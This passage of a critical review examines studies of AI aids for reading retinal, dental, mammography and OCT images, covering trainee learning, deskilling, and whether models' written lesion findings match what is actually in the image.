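The novices, third-year residents, gained ten points in all, while the experts hardly changed. By contrast, experience made no significant difference to accuracy among the optometrists reading retinal scans.

Most of the novices' gain came from the AI's answer. The heatmaps added 1.7 percentage points, or about 19 correct answers out of 1,089. Xu and colleagues conclude that explanations improve performance more than an unexplained AI can, but when they tested accuracy for significance, they compared each kind of help only with no help. Novices read significantly faster with the heatmaps than with the AI's answer alone.

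The researchers also recommend the system for teaching, but they measured performance only with the aid present, so they did not test whether novices learned from it. The AI alone was right 96.5% of the time, so a novice could have beaten the assisted average by copying every answer without learning anything about hyphae.

Other studies of trainees have the same limitation. In *AI-Assisted X-ray Fracture Detection in Residency Training* (2024), four radiology residents caught 58% of fractures without AI and 77% with it, and the three less experienced residents gained the most. These figures are a good reason to give residents AI help on night shifts, but they don't show that residents who have used the software will find more fractures without it.

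### New images without the AI

*Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026) tested learning more directly. The students had to judge from radiographs how deeply decay had spread between neighbouring teeth. After a first test, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two one-hour lessons, which the same teacher gave using the same 20 radiographs. One group saw each radiograph both plain and with coloured AI marks around suspected decay, while the other saw only the plain version.

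The next day, 79 students judged 60 tooth surfaces on new radiographs without AI. The AI group averaged 27.7 correct answers and the other group 27.4. Both groups had scored slightly higher before the lesson. The confidence interval makes a benefit of more than about five correct answers unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

Between the first and second tests, the AI group cut its time by 4.4 minutes and the other group by 4.0, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.81). The paper claims a gain in efficiency because the AI group finished the second test three minutes sooner, but that group had also been faster on the first test. The paper also suggests that AI training made students' estimates of depth more stable, but the change in average error did not differ significantly between the groups.

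The marks may not have helped students with the skill being tested. They outlined suspected decay but did not classify its depth, while students in the test were given the surfaces to judge and scored on depth. In the retinal example, this would be like getting help with finding a lesion but not with grading it. The students had also completed their radiology courses, so one more hour may have been too little to make a difference.

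In two earlier dental trials described by Alkattan and colleagues, AI-based teaching improved accuracy among students with no training in dental radiology, but not among students with clinical experience. The amount of practice may matter too. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a 2025 review, reports that medical students improved at finding hip fractures after AI training with 100 cases. In another study, students who trained on 15 chest radiographs did no better than a control group. The chest task was also harder, because the AI had to identify several kinds of finding.

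*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026) describes a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. After training, those who had studied alone scored 38 on average, those who had used computer-aided diagnosis scored 52, and those taught by an expert scored 54. Software may be a useful substitute where no teacher is available, but each average is based on very few residents.

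The table shows what the main studies measured. "New images" means images that learners had not seen before and read without AI answers.

| Study | Tested with the aid | Tested without it | New images | Control group taught without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, DR | No AI answers shown | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues, DR | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues, myopia | No | Apparently | No, same test | Yes, lectures |
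| Xu and colleagues, keratitis | Yes | Not after training | No | No |
| Alkattan and colleagues, dental decay | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Losing a skill or never acquiring it

Trainees who always see the AI's marks first may never learn to search an image. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for sonographers, points out that they would then lack the skill to notice when the AI is wrong. It also says there is no direct evidence of lost skill among sonographers.

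Evidence from the rest of medicine is limited. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) found only one study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI routinely. Doctors at four Polish centres used a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

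A fall of six points matters to patients, but the study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in the kind of patient could explain some of the fall. Because the 19 doctors were experienced, their results suggest that people can lose a skill, at least for a while, but do not show whether a beginner who learns with AI would fail to acquire it.

Two experiments with mammograms show more immediate effects. In the first, ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, which suggests that they searched less carefully where they saw no mark. In the second, radiologists received deliberately wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Neither experiment tested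 whether the harm lasted after the AI was removed.

In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight radiology residents score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest radiographs, from 0 to 18, with no AI, with AI on request, or with AI shown from the start. The residents made smaller errors with AI. When the AI was wrong by more than three points, their own error averaged a little under three, so they did not simply follow it. The researchers took this as resilience to deskilling, but it measures resistance to bad advice while the AI is present. Residents who resist bad advice could still read radiographs less well once the AI was gone.

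The dental study is somewhat reassuring because the students who had seen AI marks did as well without them as the other students. But they spent only one hour with marked images, each shown beside a plain copy, so the result may not apply to trainees who spend years in a department where the marks are always on.

### Answering before the marks appear

The usual proposal is to have trainees commit to their own reading before they see the AI's. Sánchez similarly recommends that clinicians form a hypothesis, consult the system and then investigate any disagreement. The residents in the study by Savardi and colleagues mostly preferred to see the AI's score after forming their own. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), a study of residents reading mammograms, did not test a teaching method, but it suggests that comparing the AI's output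 with one's own reading may help learning, while passively accepting that output may encourage over-reliance.

With the invented photograph, the student would first mark and name every sign they found and choose a grade. The program would then show the signs they had missed or misnamed. A student who had marked all 13 red spots as microaneurysms would see eight of the names change and could work out why the grade changed too. A student who had marked only the upper haemorrhages would learn that they had not searched the lower quadrant. If the program had shown its marks from the start, no one would have noticed either mistake.

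Requiring a click to reveal the AI's answer does not ensure that readers first commit to their own. Readers in the keratitis study saw the plain image first and had to click to see the AI's answer, but they could click without recording an answer. The learners taught by Han and colleagues had to mark lesions and choose a grade before they saw the correct diagnosis. Their progress is consistent with the proposal, but it is weak support because no comparison group saw the answers first.

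A first answer can also make people reluctant to change their minds, as happened with the medical professionals in *Calibrating Reliance*. This should matter less in a lesson, where the teacher already knows the right answer and the student has good reason to accept the correction. But the marks must be right. If dust is mislabelled as a microaneurysm, an ophthalmologist can dismiss the label, but a beginner may learn to see dust that way. Teachers can avoid this by having a specialist check the marks on a fixed set of photographs before students use them. The AI would then save the specialist some of the work of outlining lesions, and students would not need its live output.

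## Systems that list lesions or write findings for many eye diseases

Most of the retinal aids described so far cover one disease, but a patient in an eye clinic may have any of dozens. ReVision, a research system from China, covers many. For each fundus photograph, it gives the five most probable diseases, the five most probable lesions and a heatmap. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice*, showed all three to 33 ophthalmologists, whose accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.2%. Other systems write their findings in sentences. Studies of doctors using such systems have measured diagnoses and speed, but these results do not show whether the signs the AI named were in the image.

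### How ReVision matches photographs with words

ReVision learned from reports that specialists at Beijing Tongren Hospital had written on photographs from smaller hospitals. Guo and colleagues collected 485,980 photographs with their reports. Nobody had to outline lesions for this training.

One network turns a photograph into a list of 768 numbers, and another turns a text into a list of the same length. The program measures how similar the two lists are:

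s = u · v / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u is the list for the photograph and v is the list for the text. The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In training, the program takes 512 photographs with their reports and adjusts both networks so that each photograph becomes more similar to its own report than to the other 511. The error for photograph i is

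−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where sᵢᵢ is its similarity to its own report, sᵢⱼ is its similarity to report j, and τ sets how much small differences count. With only three reports, similarities of 0.3 (its own), 0.2 and 0.1, and τ at 0.1, the fraction in square brackets is 20.1/30.2, or 0.67. As the networks improve, the fraction moves towards 1 and the error towards zero.

To list lesions, the program puts names such as "hard exudates" and "drusen" through the text network, compares each with the photograph and shows the five most similar. It does the same with disease names, and needs no new training for any disease that the reports describe. ReVision detected an average of 76% of cases at 95% specificity across 30 categories of disease, on photographs from ten hospitals that the researchers had kept out of the training.

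The system produces the two lists through separate comparisons, so it does not infer the diseases from the lesions. Reports on DR often mention hard exudates, so a photograph that resembles such reports may match both the disease and the lesion even if the eye has no exudates. The system also always lists five lesions, however many the eye has. Some errors may also come from the training reports. When a report did not say which eye a finding belonged to, the researchers attached it to both, so a photograph of a healthy left eye could be paired with a description of haemorrhages in the right.

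The program makes the heatmap by comparing the name of a disease or lesion with each small patch of the photograph. Guo and colleagues checked these maps against experts' outlines of 12 kinds of lesion and found an average Dice overlap of 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match. This is a best case, because they chose the cut-off for each map that gave the closest match. They also covered the 10% of pixels with the highest scores in the maps, and the performance of RETFound, a different model, fell by 6% to 15%. This shows that the highlighted areas contain evidence of disease, but it doesn't show that ReVision used them.

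### What the readers gained, and from which part

The 33 readers came from 12 institutions and ranged from graduate students to chief physicians. Each read 154 photographs covering 21 conditions. They chose a diagnosis without help, then saw the two lists and the heatmap together and could change their answer. Senior ophthalmologists had set the reference standard using each patient's history and other examinations, such as OCT. The readers had only the photograph, which may explain why they did not do better without help.

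Trainees improved most, from 51.5% to 75.5%, a relative gain of about 47%. Guo and colleagues report gains of 26.6% for junior doctors, 19.9% for seniors and 14.1% for experts. These must also be relative gains, because percentage-point gains of that size would not fit the overall rise of 14.8 points. With help, every group scored between 72% and 76%.

The paper also gives percentages for how readers responded to the display. Converted to 1,000 readings, they come to roughly the following.

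| Reader's response | Per 1,000 readings |
|---|---|
| Changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one | 163 |
| Changed a wrong diagnosis to another wrong one | 54 |
| Changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one | 15 |
| Kept a right diagnosis that ReVision supported | 542 |
| Kept a right diagnosis against ReVision's suggestion | 27 |
| Kept a wrong diagnosis although ReVision offered the right one | 150 |
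| Kept a wrong diagnosis that ReVision supported | 50 |

Readers missed almost as many chances to correct an error as they took. Cases where a reader who was right saw a wrong suggestion were much rarer, at most 42, and readers gave up the right diagnosis in up to 15 of them. Under-reliance therefore caused far more errors than over-reliance, as in the study of brain scans by Gaube and colleagues, but readers were still quite likely to be swayed by a wrong suggestion.

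The study cannot show how much the lesion list helped, because readers saw it together with the disease list and the heatmap. The disease list gave undecided readers a shortlist of five of the 21 conditions, ranked by probability, and that alone could account for the whole gain. Measuring the effect of the lesion list would have required readings with only the disease list, followed by readings with the lesions added, as in the melanoma studies. No group looked at the photograph a second time without the AI's output, so the second look may also have helped a little.

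Readers rated the usefulness of the heatmap at 4.14 out of 5 and of each list at 4.03. These ratings measure what readers liked, which may differ from what makes them more accurate. The optometrists reading retinal scans, for example, trusted the AI more with an overlay that made their answers less accurate.

The researchers left out eyes with more than one disease. This made the answers easier to score, but a list of lesions might be most useful for the patients it excluded, because a single diagnosis doesn't account for everything in their photographs.

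### How a model writes a finding

ReVision ranks words that someone has supplied, while a vision-language model can write a sentence of its own. An image encoder first turns the photograph into numbers. A language model receives these numbers along with the user's question and produces the answer one piece of text at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process:

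P(sentence) = Π P(wordₜ | photograph, question, earlier words)

The probability of each word therefore depends on the photograph and on the words already written. After "moderate diabetic retinopathy with haemorrhages and", the next words could easily be "hard exudates", because such sentences often continue that way.

Suppose that 80% of the training reports with this beginning go on to mention hard exudates, which gives odds of 4 to 1. The photograph shows none. If the encoder is poor at detecting small yellow deposits, their absence may only halve the odds, to 2 to 1, so the model still writes "hard exudates" with a probability of 67%. A better encoder might divide the odds by 100, which would lower the probability to about 4%, but the sentence would be equally fluent with either encoder.

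A sentence can also name a real sign that did not affect the diagnosis. If the model writes "moderate diabetic retinopathy" before it lists the signs, the words for the signs cannot have affected the diagnosis. The network may have responded to the haemorrhages in the image when it chose the grade, but the sentence doesn't show whether it did.

Asking a model to list the signs first lets the diagnosis depend on them but doesn't guarantee that it will, because the model can still get the diagnosis directly from the photograph. In a concept bottleneck model, the diagnosis can come only from the sign scores. A developer could test a model that writes its findings by replacing its list of signs with "no haemorrhages or exudates" and letting it finish the answer. If it still gave "moderate" as the diagnosis, the list had little influence.

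### Language skill without much vision

FunBench, published in early 2025, suggests that the models of that time relied heavily on their language component. Wei and colleagues tested nine open models and GPT-4o on retinal images. The lesion questions covered the type, location, size and number of lesions, and random guessing would have scored 0.361 on them. One model, HuatuoGPT-Vision, scored slightly higher, at 0.374. GPT-4o scored 0.341, and the lowest score was 0.108.

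The models did worst at counting, which grading severe DR can require, and none did better than guessing. Most did no better than chance at telling a left eye from a right one, although the position of the optic disc shows which it is.

Wei and colleagues also tested the parts separately. For the language part, they described a sign, such as "white or yellowish deposits with sharp margins", and asked what it was. InternVL2.5 scored 0.831 at recognising lesions from such descriptions but 0.391 from the image alone, so it could not reliably link the terms it understood to what appeared in the retina.

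The ranking of the complete models closely followed that of their language parts (a correlation of 0.917) and was almost unrelated to that of their image encoders (0.055). Only nine models were ranked, all of them fairly small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But the result fits the concern about written findings. A model with good language and poor vision is likely to list signs that suit the diagnosis, whatever is in the photograph.

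### Scoring the evidence separately from the answer

A model can give the right answer for the wrong reasons, so scoring only the answer will miss signs that the model invented. *Towards Clinically Interpretable Ophthalmic VQA via Spatially-Grounded Lesion Evidence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with FundusGround, a collection of 72,706 questions on 10,719 fundus photographs. For each question, the model must give an answer, name the type of lesion that supports it and say where the lesion is.

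The locations come from a standard grid centred on the fovea, with a central circle and two rings around it. Each ring is divided into four quadrants, which makes nine regions in total. A lesion belongs to every region it overlaps, even slightly. A complete response might be "yes" to DR, with soft exudates in the upper part of the outer ring.

The researchers scored the lesion types and the regions separately with F1, which is calculated the same way as the Dice overlap between lists of signs in the melanoma study. The invented photograph from the first section has four types of sign. A model that listed haemorrhages, hard exudates and drusen would identify two of the four, so its F1 would be 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57.

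The table compares GPT-4o, which had no special training for the test, with Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model that Wang and colleagues trained on both the answers and the lesion evidence. All figures are percentages.

| Type of question | GPT-4o: answer | Lesion type | Location | Trained Qwen3-VL: answer | Lesion type | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 13.0 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 | 24.3 |
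| Closed | 45.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 54.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 |
| One correct option | 40.0 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 85.6 | 42.0 | 32.0 |
| Several correct options | 7.0 | 7.7 | 3.9 | 69.3 | 34.7 | 23.4 |

GPT-4o's lesion scores are extremely low. Naming one of the nine regions at random would score higher than 0.5%, so the answer format may be part of the problem. A program extracted the lesions by searching the text for set patterns, and it may have missed lesions that were worded differently. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and the others in the test had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these scores don't show how well the largest models of 2026 would do.

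Training on lesions as well as answers, rather than answers alone, raised the share of questions with several correct options that MedGemma-1.5, a medical model from Google, answered correctly by about 26 percentage points. But the lesion evidence remained much less accurate than the answers. If the lesion score is an average over the questions, the trained Qwen model named exactly the right lesion types for at most 42% of the questions with one correct option. It answered 86% of those questions correctly, so for at least 43% of them it must have given a correct answer with an incomplete or wrong list of lesions.

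Location was the weakest part, and it got worse on photographs from outside the training collections. MedGemma-1.5's location score for questions with several correct options was 33.1% on the main test and 19.5% on two outside collections. The gain in correct answers from adding the lesion evidence to the training could also shrink on outside photographs. For Lingshu, another medical model, the score on questions with several correct options rose from 40.1% to 57.3% on the main test, but only from 50.2% to 52.2% on outside photographs.

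In one example, MedGemma-1.5 graded an eye as moderate after training on answers alone. After training with lesions, it correctly graded the eye as severe and named several relevant signs, but put some of them in the wrong regions. Wang and colleagues see this as better reasoning about the disease. However, the criteria for a severe grade depend on which quadrants contain the signs, so misplaced signs are an odd basis for that grade. The model may have learned that severe eyes have long lists of lesions.

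FundusGround can expose invented or misplaced signs, but it does not test whether the model used the signs it named. The trained models list lesions before answering, which the researchers describe as reasoning over lesions before predicting the answer. The higher scores might also come from the extra information in training, which could teach the image encoder to detect lesions even if the written list had no effect on the answer.

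### An earlier system that calculates the link

*An interpretable and interactive deep learning algorithm* (Son, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, built three years before FundusGround, that links named findings to diseases through a calculation users can inspect. The first part of the system is a network trained on 103,262 photographs to recognise 15 findings, such as haemorrhage, drusen and damage to the optic disc. The second part uses features from the first to diagnose eight conditions, including DR, macular degeneration and suspected glaucoma.

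To show how much a finding mattered, the program calculates the probability of the disease twice, once as if the finding were certainly present (p₁) and once as if it were certainly absent (p₀). It then compares the odds:

ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

If the probability of diabetic retinopathy is 0.80 with haemorrhage and 0.20 without it, the odds are 4 and 0.25, and the odds ratio is 16. The display shows up to three findings with a ratio above 2.72. A sentence written by a vision-language model includes no such ratio for the signs it names.

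As in a concept bottleneck model, the user can change a finding and see the new diagnosis. In one example, the system wrongly diagnosed DR because it had overestimated haemorrhage, and lowering the haemorrhage score removed the diagnosis. Son and colleagues suggest correcting findings in this way when the system mistakes a stain on the camera lens for a sign of disease.

The system's ratios were similar to the links between findings and diseases in the annotations of 57 ophthalmologists. Both linked DR with haemorrhages and hard exudates. But the annotations show which findings and diseases the ophthalmologists recorded together, not which findings they based their diagnoses on. Their annotations linked epiretinal membrane to macular holes because the two often occur in the same eye. The system linked a diagnosis of epiretinal membrane only to the visible membrane itself, which makes more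 sense as a reason.

A finding's name can still leave out details that the system used. "Haemorrhage" covered everything from small dots to bleeding into the vitreous, and Son and colleagues found that the features behind it differed between diseases, with dots and blots in DR and flame shapes over a wide area in blocked veins. The second part receives these features, so the diagnosis can depend on differences that the display does not show, as with concept leakage.

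The system diagnoses DR at any stage, but its 15 findings do not include microaneurysms, the only sign of the mildest form. Some findings were also less reliable on photographs from other sources. In a French collection, the system detected drusen in only 42.5% of the eyes that had them. The experiments compared the system with doctors but did not test whether doctors made better decisions when using it.

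### Written assistance in clinical tests

The strongest evidence that such a system can help doctors comes from a randomised trial of EyeFM, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. EyeFM combines a language model with image networks trained on 14.5 million retinal images of five kinds. According to the commentary *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (2026), the trial included 668 participants and randomised 16 ophthalmologists to work with or without EyeFM.

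AlphaGalileo's *Ophthalmic Foundation Models* reports that the ophthalmologists with EyeFM made the correct diagnosis in 92.2% of cases, compared with 75.4% for those without it, and took 63.3 seconds less on average to write a report. Ohio State University, one of the participating institutions, gives the number of randomised ophthalmologists as 44 in *Clinical trial shows “eye care copilot” can improve retinal disease diagnoses*. The number matters because one exceptionally good or poor doctor can affect dozens of patients' results, and with 16 doctors, chance could have made the two groups unequal in skill.

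A gain of almost 17 points is large, and unlike most of the experiments described earlier, this one involved patients. But the gain came from the whole assistant, including its diagnoses. Neither accuracy nor writing time shows whether the signs in a report were in the image. A doctor could reach the right diagnosis, save a minute and still record an exudate that was not in the image. The next doctor might then think that the exudate had disappeared.

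*Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025) studied AMIE, a medical language model from Google, using written descriptions of 100 patients and no images. Nine ophthalmologists took part, and three of them assessed each description. The doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses and a plan, then saw AMIE's response, which set out the findings, the possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and recommendations for tests and treatment.

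The doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 83.7% of their answers before they saw AMIE's response and in about 87% afterwards. They ranked the correct diagnosis significantly higher overall (p = 0.0014), and all three doctors agreed on the first choice in 77% of cases, up from 66%. AMIE alone was right 83% of the time, no better than the doctors, so they must have done more than copy it. Residents, who started with the highest score, did not benefit; they went from 90% to 89%.

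In this study, AMIE worked from written descriptions rather than photographs, so the results do not show how well it would find signs in an image. If a description mentions eight blot haemorrhages, someone has already found them and distinguished them from microaneurysms. The doctors could check AMIE's list of findings against the text. The descriptions were also tidier than most real cases, because the people who wrote them had a particular diagnosis in mind. One doctor described a risk that the averages do not reflect: "when the AI feels inappropriate, I start to doubt my own judgement."

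### A draft list of signs for residents

*Co-Annotator* (Li, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a written list of signs on its own, though it uses OCT scans instead of photographs. The system is meant to help residents identify wet macular degeneration. One model, trained on eye-tracking recordings, draws a heatmap of where specialists would probably look. Another, a version of MedGemma trained on specialists' spoken descriptions, fills the comment box with a draft list of signs that the resident can edit. It has a vocabulary of 12 signs.

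In the main experiment, eight residents read 15 eyes without help, 15 with the heatmap and the draft, and another 15 without help. They only had to decide whether each eye was normal or had wet macular degeneration.

| Average result | Before | With both aids | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 83.3% | 93.3% | 88.3% |
| Signs recorded per diseased eye | 1.1 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Time editing the comment | 7.2 s | 2.4 s | 5.7 s |
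| Time to reach a diagnosis | 10.8 s | 13.3 s | 7.4 s |
| Total time per eye | 26.0 s | 22.1 s | 19.6 s |

The aids made the notes much fuller and quicker to write. Neither the rise in accuracy (p = 0.094) nor the reduction in total time while the aids were present was statistically significant. Residents were faster afterwards than before, but this could be due to practice, because they all did the blocks in the same order. The number of signs they recorded fell back to about two per diseased eye once the draft was gone.

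An earlier experiment tested the aids separately. With only the draft, four residents recorded 5.8 signs per diseased eye, up from 2.3, but their accuracy did not change significantly. The heatmap alone had no significant effect on accuracy or speed while it was present. Li and colleagues conclude that the two aids work better together than either alone, but they compared different experiments with different groups of residents, whose starting speeds also differed.

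More signs in the notes are an improvement only if those signs are present. In the main experiment, residents kept 85.5% of the 497 signs that the drafts suggested, deleted the rest and added 19 of their own. Li and colleagues treat this as active editing, but the signs that residents kept could still include errors they had missed.

The study counted only terms outside the fixed vocabulary as "hallucinations", and found three, which appeared 11 times. If the model wrote "subretinal fluid" for an eye without any, the count would miss the error because the term is in the vocabulary. In a separate test of whether a given sign was present, the model was right 80% of the time. Li and colleagues judged the drafts by how closely the wording matched the specialists' descriptions, and they acknowledge that such scores measure fluency rather than clinical accuracy.

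Some residents used one aid to check the other. One said they felt confident when the text mentioned fluid and a spot was highlighted on the scan. But the heatmap and the text come from separate models, and the specialists' eye movements reflected their whole review of a scan, not their search for a particular sign, so a highlight does not mark the fluid that the text mentions. The two models may agree because both detected something abnormal, which is some evidence of disease but does not confirm the sign named in the text.

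The residents wanted to know why each area was highlighted, and in an earlier round most of those asked wanted to click on a sign in the text and see it on the scan. Li and colleagues plan to add this feature. It would make an invented sign much easier to catch, because the reader could look at the spot and see nothing there. The model would also have to locate signs reliably, and in FundusGround location was the hardest skill for models to learn.
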